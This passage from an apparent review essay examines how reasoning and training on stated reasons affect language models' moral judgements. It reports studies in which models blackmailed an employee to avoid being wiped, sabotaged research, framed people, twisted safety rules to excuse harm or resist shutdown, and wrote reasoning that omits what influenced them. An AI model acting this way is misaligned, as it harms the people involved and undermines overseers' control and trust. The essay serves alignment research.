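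Madur also wrote the scenarios alone, and no independent panel checked them. Gemini's lowest setting still allows a little reasoning, so "off" does not always mean fully off. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) reports that models can keep reasoning in their visible output after users switch thinking off. 33 tokens is only a sentence or two, so Claude's stable verdicts are weak evidence of what longer reasoning would do.

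Still, other researchers have found only small effects from reasoning. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 models dilemmas such as whether to kill a gang's leader to save hostages, then changed a detail, such as by making the hostages the decision-maker's own family. These changes typically made a model 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the moral rule. They ran their main tests with reasoning off, and turning it on made only marginal differences.

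Reasoning may also affect one part of a moral judgement and not another. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) asked seven models, with reasoning off and on, about two patients who need the same kidney, one of whom has a history of, say, heavy drinking. Most models held the drinker more responsible with reasoning on than off, which brought them closer to people's ratings. But while most people gave the kidney to the other patient, the models mostly preferred to decide at random, and reasoning, if anything, strengthened that preference. The models' answers may still be consistent, because someone can think both that a man is responsible for his drinking and that doctors shouldn't ration treatment by blame. The models did rate such rationing as unfair.

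### Does deliberation make verdicts steadier?

If reasoning directs a model to what matters in a case, its verdict should depend less on how someone asks. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested this with posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink tea with caffeine, which makes her anxious. Three of four models blamed nobody. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", those three blamed him.

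The researchers then varied the instructions while keeping the posts the same. Asking for an explanation before the verdict, instead of after it, changed 22.8 per cent of verdicts on 100 posts, but moving the same instructions to another part of the prompt changed 22.5 per cent. Repeating a question unchanged produced a different verdict about 8 per cent of the time. Explaining first probably does have an effect of its own, because it led models to blame both sides or neither more often, whereas moving the instructions led them to blame one side more often. But the number of changed verdicts is a poor measure of that effect.

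Four models built to reason at length were not much more consistent, and changes to the instructions altered 19.4 per cent of their verdicts. In the written reasoning of three of them, van Nuenen and Sachdeva looked for passages that re-check a conclusion or consider another reading of the story. When a model re-checked under all three sets of instructions, its verdicts agreed across them 38 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent when it never re-checked. Different models tended to re-check on the same posts, so ambiguous posts probably cause both the re-checking and the disagreement. The lower agreement is therefore not good evidence that re-checking makes verdicts less consistent.

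Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the models' explanations are best seen as rationalisations, because their wording shifts with the instructions and the verdicts. I don't think this follows, because the wording would also shift if different reasons had led the model to a different verdict.

### Does it make them more accurate?

Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens (2025), in *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models*, tested 12 models on four collections of moral questions with recorded answers. Asking for reasons before the verdict raised accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average. Telling the models to reason from first principles raised it by 7.3 points. The second figure is a little inflated, because the researchers chose that prompt from six after it did best on the same questions with two of the same models.

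"Accuracy" here means matching the recorded answers. Higher accuracy is an improvement if reasoning helps a model detect a broken promise that it would otherwise have missed. But if the people who supplied the answers shared a prejudice, a model would also score higher by reproducing it. Musschenga's doubt about comparing people's intuitive and reasoned decisions therefore applies to models too.

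### Does it bring conduct into line?

Researchers can avoid this difficulty by comparing what a model does with what it judges to be right. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) examined two models, Llama-3.1 and OLMo-3, that sometimes act against their own stated judgement. Asking them to think about what was at stake before acting brought their choices closer to that judgement, and did so more than a non-moral task of the same length. The comparison is needed because writing extra text of any kind might have changed the choices. After moral deliberation, Llama-3.1's tendency to break the norm was about 30 per cent of its level after the non-moral task. For OLMo-3 the figure was about 72 per cent, although a length limit nearly always cut its reasoning short.

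Just naming the relevant norm produced about a third of the effect in OLMo-3, with a wide margin of error (18 to 64 per cent). Some of the apparent effect of reasoning may therefore come from being reminded of the norm, as it may have for the people in Ng and colleagues' experiments.

The largest effect of reasoning appears in *HarvestBench* (2026), which tests whether models acting as agents will give something up to avoid driving over animals. When the instructions included a moral reminder, turning reasoning off raised the share of animals killed from 4.5 to 94.3 per cent for Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, and from 5.4 to 60.9 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. Without the reminder, the models killed more than 90 per cent of the animals whether they reasoned or not. So reasoning helped them apply a moral consideration they had been given, but it hardly ever led them to raise one themselves.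 This may help explain why Madur's effects were so small, since a trolley problem is obviously a moral question, whereas an agent busy with another task can easily fail to consider morality.

### Do high-minded reasons mean anything?

Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, examined the reasons models give for their verdicts. They gave 13 models six dilemmas, including the Heinz dilemma and the trolley problem, and had another language model assign each answer to one of Kohlberg's stages of moral development. That model put 86 per cent of the answers at the two highest stages. Kasat and colleagues estimate that about 20 per cent of human answers belong there. Asking the models to reason step by step made no statistically significant difference. Some models' choices also seemed to belong to a lower stage than the reasons they gave for them.

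Kasat and colleagues suggest that this is "moral ventriloquism", meaning that training has taught the models to talk like mature moral reasoners without the development that such talk normally reflects. They present this as a hypothesis, and their evidence is weaker than the term implies.

The scores are uncertain. Three judge models gave similar averages, but developers train all such models to favour talk of rights and dignity, so the judges could share a bias. No human scored the answers as a check. The human comparison is also weak. Kasat and colleagues attribute it partly to a 2018 study of self-driving car dilemmas by Awad and colleagues, which collected people's choices but not their reasons.

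The dilemmas are also famous. Decades of published commentary on Heinz discuss the right to life and the limits of property, and a model can reproduce that commentary without reasoning about the dilemma. This is a good reason to suspect that the models borrowed their answers to these six dilemmas, but we can't infer from it how they would handle an unfamiliar one.

Two answers at the same stage can rely on quite different considerations, as when one appeals to a dying woman's right to life and another to what a patient would want to know. Kasat and colleagues say that models which score the same on different dilemmas are giving identical outputs to different problems, but that doesn't follow even if the scores are right. A moral philosopher would presumably also score near the top on all six dilemmas, and nobody would conclude that she was reciting. We also shouldn't expect a program trained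 on adults' writing to pass through the stages of childhood.

Choices that contradict the stated reasons would be much better evidence. However, someone can defend either answer to a dilemma at any of Kohlberg's stages, so to assign a choice to stage three or four, Kasat and colleagues must assume something that isn't in his theory. A model would contradict itself more clearly if it argued that life matters more than property and then said, without further explanation, that Heinz must let his wife die. Kasat and colleagues also found that reasons and choices broadly matched in most models.

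Evidence from models' internal activity counts modestly against the idea that their moral reasoning is only a matter of wording. Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, found that three models respond to questions about rules and questions about consequences with separable patterns of internal activity. Artificially strengthening one of these patterns corrected mistakes on questions about rules and left judgements about consequences unchanged. So the two styles of reasoning differ in more than vocabulary. Shi calls this sensitivity to styles of moral reasoning and does not claim that the models have moral principles of their own.

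### Marking the argument instead of the verdict

Classifying a reason by Kohlberg's stages doesn't show whether it is a good one for the case. *MoReBench* (2025) tries to measure that. For 1,000 scenarios, fifty-three people with training in moral philosophy wrote more than 23,000 criteria, each weighted by importance. In a scenario about a chess team that uses an AI tutor, for example, good reasoning should make the connection that players who rely on the tutor may stop thinking for themselves and do worse in the coming tournament. GPT-5 mini's reasoning made this connection, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's did not.

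The criteria do not favour one conclusion. When experts wrote careful arguments for opposite answers to 30 of the scenarios, the two sets scored almost the same, at 0.53 and 0.55. People can therefore assess moral reasoning without first agreeing on the right verdict.

On average, the reasoning of 14 models met 81 per cent of the criteria for avoiding harmful advice, but only 53 per cent for identifying what matters and 48 per cent for weighing considerations against each other. Models that do well in mathematics or programming did not reliably do well on these criteria. The models tested were the leading ones of 2025, so the method is more useful than the scores for judging current models.

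Comparisons between the models need care. Companies such as OpenAI and Google often release only a summary of a model's reasoning, which may omit points in the full text. Longer reasoning also has more chances to meet a criterion, which may be why smaller models often beat larger ones from the same company. A language model again marked the answers, though two human experts had graded a sample to check its marking.

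### What the written reasoning can leave out

A model's argument can get a perfect score even if it didn't produce the verdict. The verdict depends on both the question and the reasoning, so something in the question can affect the verdict directly, without appearing in the reasoning. Training that rewards correct answers gives the model no particular incentive to mention that influence.

Researchers often test for this by planting hints, as Li and colleagues did, and checking whether a model that follows a hint mentions it. Kasat and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues, which found that the written reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 often fails to reflect how they reached their answers. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers with 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time but helpful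 ones less than 2 per cent of the time. A reader who saw only the results for harmful hints might wrongly conclude that R1 reports everything that influences it.

The problem also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary questions. Suppose a model says yes when asked whether river A is longer than river B, and also says yes when asked in a separate conversation whether B is longer than A. If it gives a plausible argument each time, at least one argument probably didn't determine the answer. Models trained to reason at length did better on these tests but were still not entirely faithful.

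Written reasoning can still affect a model's answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) inserted mistakes into models' reasoning and checked whether the final answers changed. The answers depended heavily on the reasoning in some tasks and very little in others. This kind of test is harder to interpret for a moral case. If someone deletes the sentence about the young man's refusal from a model's reasoning about the surgeon, the refusal is still in the question, so an unchanged verdict would not show that it made no difference.

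Comparing verdicts can reveal an influence that the reasoning never mentions. A model might judge a man more harshly because he is an immigrant but write an argument that deals only with what he did, and a reader might find nothing wrong with that argument. Madur included ten cases in three versions each, which differed only in details such as a person's race, religion or nationality. DeepSeek's verdict depended on the version in three of the ten cases with reasoning off and in one with reasoning on. GPT-5.5 and Qwen each went from two cases to one, while Claude and Gemini stayed at one.

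## Does teaching a model the reasons for its values change how it acts?

When a model reasons before it answers, the reasoning affects only that conversation. Developers can also put reasons into the material they train a model on, hoping it will then act well in situations the training never covered. Anthropic has tried this with a document it calls Claude's constitution, which states how its Claude models should behave and why. Other developers call such a document a model specification.

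### Good conduct with and without reasons

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes committed serious misconduct in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model handling a company's email learns that an employee is about to wipe the model and is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair if he went ahead. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to train such misconduct out of Claude Sonnet 4. The model misbehaved 22 per cent of the time on average across three tests, which gave it the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

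They first wrote many similar dilemmas, collected Claude's answers and kept about 10,000 in which it did nothing wrong. Training on these lowered the rate only to 15 per cent, although every example showed the conduct they wanted.

They then collected new answers with extra instructions in the prompt. The most effective instructions were to admit uncertainty, oppose deception, and object openly to unjust rules while leaving final decisions to people. The researchers deleted the instructions before training, so the model learned only from the answers. They again kept only answers that showed good conduct, but these gave fuller reasons for it. In one, the model noted that altering performance data would be falsifying records, called the comparison it faced unfair, and planned to say so through proper channels. Training on these answers lowered the rate to about 3 per cent.

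All these dilemmas resembled the tests, so the model might have learned only how to handle that sort of story. Kutasov and colleagues therefore made another training set, in which the *user* faces a dilemma and asks Claude for advice. They produced it in six steps:

1. They divided the constitution into small sections.
2. They generated situations in which someone needs help with a difficult problem, such as a copyright dispute about AI-generated content.
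3. Claude drafted the user's message.
4. Claude reviewed the message and improved it.
5. Claude answered, with extra instructions to follow the constitution.
6. Claude reread the conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit it as closely as possible.

| Further training of Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text (tokens) | Misconduct in the tests |
|---|---|---|
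| None | – | 22% |
| Good conduct in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users in dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice set worked as well as training on 28 times as much text that resembled the tests. The model trained on the advice set also did best on a broader automated check for misconduct. Anthropic had instead trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the tests, and it hardly ever blackmailed anyone. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

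### Reasons, or just better answers?

One of Kutasov and colleagues' own findings casts doubt on their summary of these results, that "the reasons matter more than the actions". When they left out the final rewrite, the advice set lowered misconduct only to 19 per cent. Claude had written those answers under instructions to follow the constitution, so they presumably contained plenty of ethical reasoning, yet they hardly helped. The rewrite may have improved the reasons, the advice or both.

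The fall from 15 to 3 per cent has a similar problem. The extra instructions were to be open and to defer to people, so they probably changed what the model did in the examples as well as how it explained itself. Researchers could separate the effect of the reasons from that of the actions by training three copies of the model on answers that recommend the same act, with good reasons in one set, bad reasons in another and none in the third.

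In *Learning to Diagnose and Correct Moral Errors in Large Language Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) made part of this comparison with much smaller models. They trained some copies only to correct replies that contain something morally wrong. Other copies also learned to write a diagnosis before correcting the reply, covering what it implies, what would follow from it and which moral value it violates. A diagnosis is most useful when a remark contains no offensive word, such as "let's donate a boat for them to go home", said of immigrants.

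They tested the copies on harmful replies that users had tricked other models into giving. The smallest model removed the harm from 90 per cent of these replies if it had learned to write a full diagnosis, and from 61 per cent if it had learned from corrections alone. For the largest model, the figures were 94 and 89 per cent. The kind of reasoning mattered, since training on ordinary step-by-step reasoning gave worse results than training on corrections alone in two of the three models.

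Chen and colleagues also checked whether the models' corrections depended on the diagnosis. When they replaced the wrongs listed in the diagnosis with random alternatives, the corrected replies became somewhat closer in meaning to the material the models should have removed. The models therefore seem to use the diagnosis to some extent.

The researchers produced the diagnoses in the training examples by giving another model the correct verdict and the corrected reply and asking it to explain them. Many of these explanations are therefore rationalisations, but the smaller models still learned something useful from them. The child in Levine's example may likewise learn something useful from her parent's complaint about taxes.

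An and Du (2025), in *MoralReason*, rewarded a model for its reasons as well as its choices. They used dilemmas on which people disagree, such as whether to kill a wounded enemy who will soon be able to fight again. They used Claude to determine what a utilitarian, a deontologist and a virtue ethicist (who asks what a person of good character would do) would choose in each. They then trained a separate copy of a small model, Qwen3-4B, to follow each theory. An answer earned 3 points if its choice matched the theory and lost 1 if it didn't. It also earned 0.3 points for each word it used from a list associated with the theory, up to a total of 2.

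They tested the copies on 50 new dilemmas and scored how closely each followed a theory:

Score for theory f = exp(s_f / τ) ÷ the sum of exp(s_g / τ) over all three theories g

Here s_f is the share of the model's choices that match theory f, and τ controls how much the score magnifies differences between theories. The utilitarian copy's score for its theory rose from 0.21 to 0.96 and the deontological copy's rose from 0.21 to 0.66, but the virtue copy's didn't improve.

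These scores are not percentages of correct choices. If τ were 0.1, for example, a copy whose choices matched utilitarianism 80 per cent of the time and each of the other theories 40 per cent of the time would score 0.96. An and Du also reported each copy's best score at any point in training on the same 50 dilemmas, which inflates the results.

The copies learned to choose differently in new cases, but we can't tell how much the reasons contributed, because An and Du did not train a copy on choices alone for comparison. A model can also earn points for using a theory's vocabulary in a bad argument. An and Du point out that a wrong choice with the right vocabulary still earns less than a right choice without it. This scoring discourages wrong choices, but it doesn't make the argument any better.

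The Claude results raise two further doubts. The figures are Anthropic's own, and outsiders can't repeat the experiments because they don't have Claude's weights. The model may also have recognised that it was being tested. It could not have read about the blackmail test in Sonnet 4's initial training, which Anthropic completed before publishing the test. But a story in which an AI discovers an affair just before its shutdown is rather contrived, and Kutasov and colleagues think the model takes it for the opening of a drama. Training on ethical dilemmas might make a model better at noticing when someone is testing its ethics. The advice set's success on the broader check makes this less likely to be the whole explanation, though the model may have recognised that check as a test too.

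### Cheese and the meaning of examples

A set of examples usually fits more than one principle. A model that learns to prefer cream cheese to Brie might be learning to like affordable things, American things or just cream cheese. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tried to control which lesson a model learns by teaching it the reasons first. Their method, midtraining, trains the model on documents that discuss its specification, after its initial training on text and before its fine-tuning on examples of conduct.

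Researchers gave two copies of a small Llama model different documents. The first copy's documents explained certain cheese preferences by affordability, and the second's explained the same preferences by pro-American values. The researchers then trained both copies on the same conversations about cheese. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

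The documents might have had this effect without changing what the model learned from the cheese. A model that reads many pro-American documents may become more pro-American anyway. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment with six models and calculated

I = T(documents and cheese) − T(cheese only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

where T measures how strongly the model shows the value in question. If I is above zero, the documents and the examples together do more than their separate effects would add up to. With six models and two values, there were twelve results. Seven were above zero by more than chance would explain, though one of these only marginally, and five were not. Llama scored 0.16 for pro-American values and −0.04 for affordability, while another model, Mistral Nemo, scored 0.01 and 0.20.

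Teaching a model reasons first can change what it learns from the same examples, but not reliably. Baines and colleagues had to reconstruct some of the missing data and scoring methods, which may partly explain why their result differed from the original.

### Blackmail again

Li and colleagues also tested whether midtraining reduces misconduct in dilemmas like Kyle's. They wrote a specification that explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the argument that the end justifies the means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They trained two Qwen models on documents about this specification, then on short conversations that showed the right conduct.

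| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before either stage | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents first, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

This work came from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, but anyone can download the Qwen models, so outsiders could check it. When Baines and colleagues retested the released versions, they found misconduct rates of 3 and 11 per cent after both stages, so the falls are real, at least on these tests. But most of the improvement for Qwen3 came from the conversations, which lowered the rate to 14 per cent without any documents. Those conversations included written reasoning, so this was not a comparison of training with and without reasons.

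The documents' advantage also shrank as the number of example conversations grew. With up to 80,000 conversations that included reasoning, Qwen3's misconduct fell almost to zero whether or not it had trained on the documents. Li and colleagues suggest that midtraining may add little when a developer can do a great deal of training in reasoning. A harder test might reveal a difference, since neither version could improve much further on this one. With fewer examples, Qwen3 needed about a tenth as many conversations with reasoning to do equally well if it had trained on the documents.

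Another experiment compared explaining rules with making them more detailed. Li and colleagues wrote three specifications with the same five rules. The first gave only the rules, the second added the reasons for them, and the third split them into many subrules and was as long as the second. Both longer versions reduced misconduct, but the gap between them was larger in how often models reinterpreted a safety rule to justify doing harm. Qwen2.5 did this 20 per cent of the time with the rules alone, 12 per cent with subrules and 2 per cent with explanations. For Qwen3 the figures were 6, 2 and 0 per cent.

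This is some of the better evidence that giving reasons for a rule has an effect that adding detail does not. A model might twist a rule about protecting the company into a reason to prevent its own shutdown, but that is harder to do if the rule comes with an explanation of its purpose.

### Were the dispositions already there?

Li and colleagues taught the reasons before the conduct, which reverses Aristotle's order. Kutasov and colleagues did the same in separate experiments, training a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs before it had learned to hold conversations. This lowered its blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, and in related experiments the benefit lasted through later training. An and Du, and Chen and colleagues, taught reasons and conduct together. None of these experiments shows whether a model that already has settled dispositions can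 learn to act on reasons.

The advice experiment bears on this because Claude Sonnet 4 had already been through its ordinary training. The model that trained on similar dilemmas had too, but the advice result is more informative. Claude's own conduct improved even though, in the advice set, it never faces a dilemma and only tells other people what they should do and why.

However, Sonnet 4 could already reason about ethics. It wrote the training answers itself, with the help of instructions and the constitution, so the training gave it little moral knowledge that it could not already produce when prompted. Instead, the training seems to have made the model use that knowledge without being asked. This is encouraging for a second stage of training, but it does not show that the model had learned to describe its earlier dispositions, as the models in the vacuum-cleaner experiment partly could.

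Another risk of training on documents is that the model may learn the constitution as a description of someone else. Kutasov and colleagues found that models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked "what do you think". The difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

### A few examples against many documents

Baines and colleagues tested how firmly models hold a taught principle by inventing a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. Under the Charter, the clerk first checks which crews are qualified, then favours those that have had the fewest voyages that year. The rival principle is to hire the cheapest crew. They trained a model with about 110 billion parameters on documents about the Charter, then on 8,192 assignments in which both principles gave the same answer. When the principles later conflicted, the model followed the Charter 90 per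 cent of the time.

The researchers then repeated the training but replaced 164 of the assignments (2 per cent) with ones that favoured the cheapest crew over the Charter's choice. The model followed the Charter only 13 per cent of the time, though in conversation it endorsed the Charter about as often as before. In a related experiment, another model quoted phrases from the Charter in its written reasoning, used them to narrow down the crews, and then often chose the cheapest one anyway.

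Describing a rule also worked less well than giving examples of it. When the assignments demonstrated five of the Charter's seven clauses, the documents raised compliance with the other two from 19 to 53 per cent in the largest model and from 26 to 37 per cent in a smaller one. The gain shrank when the researchers removed the worked examples of those two clauses from the documents, leaving only descriptions.

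The Charter is a procedure and gives no reasons for its rules, so a principle with a good argument behind it might survive better. Baines and colleagues tested Li and colleagues' own specification, and their results suggest that it does, though only to a limited extent. When they replaced 2 per cent of Qwen2.5's good examples with examples of bad conduct, misconduct rose from 6 to 31 per cent in the model that had trained on the documents, and was 65 per cent in the model that had not. With 20 per cent bad examples, misconduct in the model that had trained on the documents returned to 67 per cent, about the same as before either stage of training.

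Most of these results come from a single training run per condition, and frontier companies may have better methods than those they publish. The companies' own findings also differ. Baines and colleagues cite work by Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI, in which the effects of midtraining tended to disappear after the models were trained to reason.

### Can a case change the principle?

Reflective equilibrium lets people revise their principles as well as their verdicts, but Anthropic's procedure for making the advice set revises only Claude's answers. If a section of the constitution were wrong about some case, the final rewrite would make the answer worse, and no later step would lead anyone to reconsider the section.

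*Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* makes a similar criticism of constitutional training in general. The paper compares the raw text a model learns from to a person's first intuitions, and compares human raters' preferred answers to a person's considered judgements. Repeated rounds of training and criticism then resemble reflection, except that the constitution usually stays fixed. The paper proposes measuring how well the model's judgements fit its constitution and relevant background theories, and having people review the constitution when conflicts persist. Testers who provoke a bad answer would then have found a possible counterexample to a principle as well as a fault to fix in the model.

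The paper also argues that only the designers can genuinely reflect, because language models lack consciousness and real understanding. But the imaginary people in Beisbart and colleagues' simulations revised both their principles and their commitments without being conscious. Researchers could find out whether a model can do the same without first settling whether it is conscious.

So far the signs are not good. The 164 contrary assignments changed what the AI clerk did but barely changed the principle it endorsed. A person seeking equilibrium would have rejected those assignments as mistakes or amended the Charter to account for cost. The Qwen models that reinterpreted their safety rules did adjust a principle to fit a case, but they did so to excuse the harm they went on to do.

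Horne and colleagues found that people agreed less with a principle about saving lives after judging the transplant case. Researchers could run a similar test on a model by teaching it a rule and its purpose, then presenting a case where following the rule defeats that purpose. A model that can examine its principles should propose an amendment, explain why the purpose supports it, and apply it to further cases, including some where the old rule would be more convenient. It should also keep the rule when a case gives no good reason to change it. Even then, the model would return to the old rule in its next conversation unless its developers accepted the amendment and trained it on the change.
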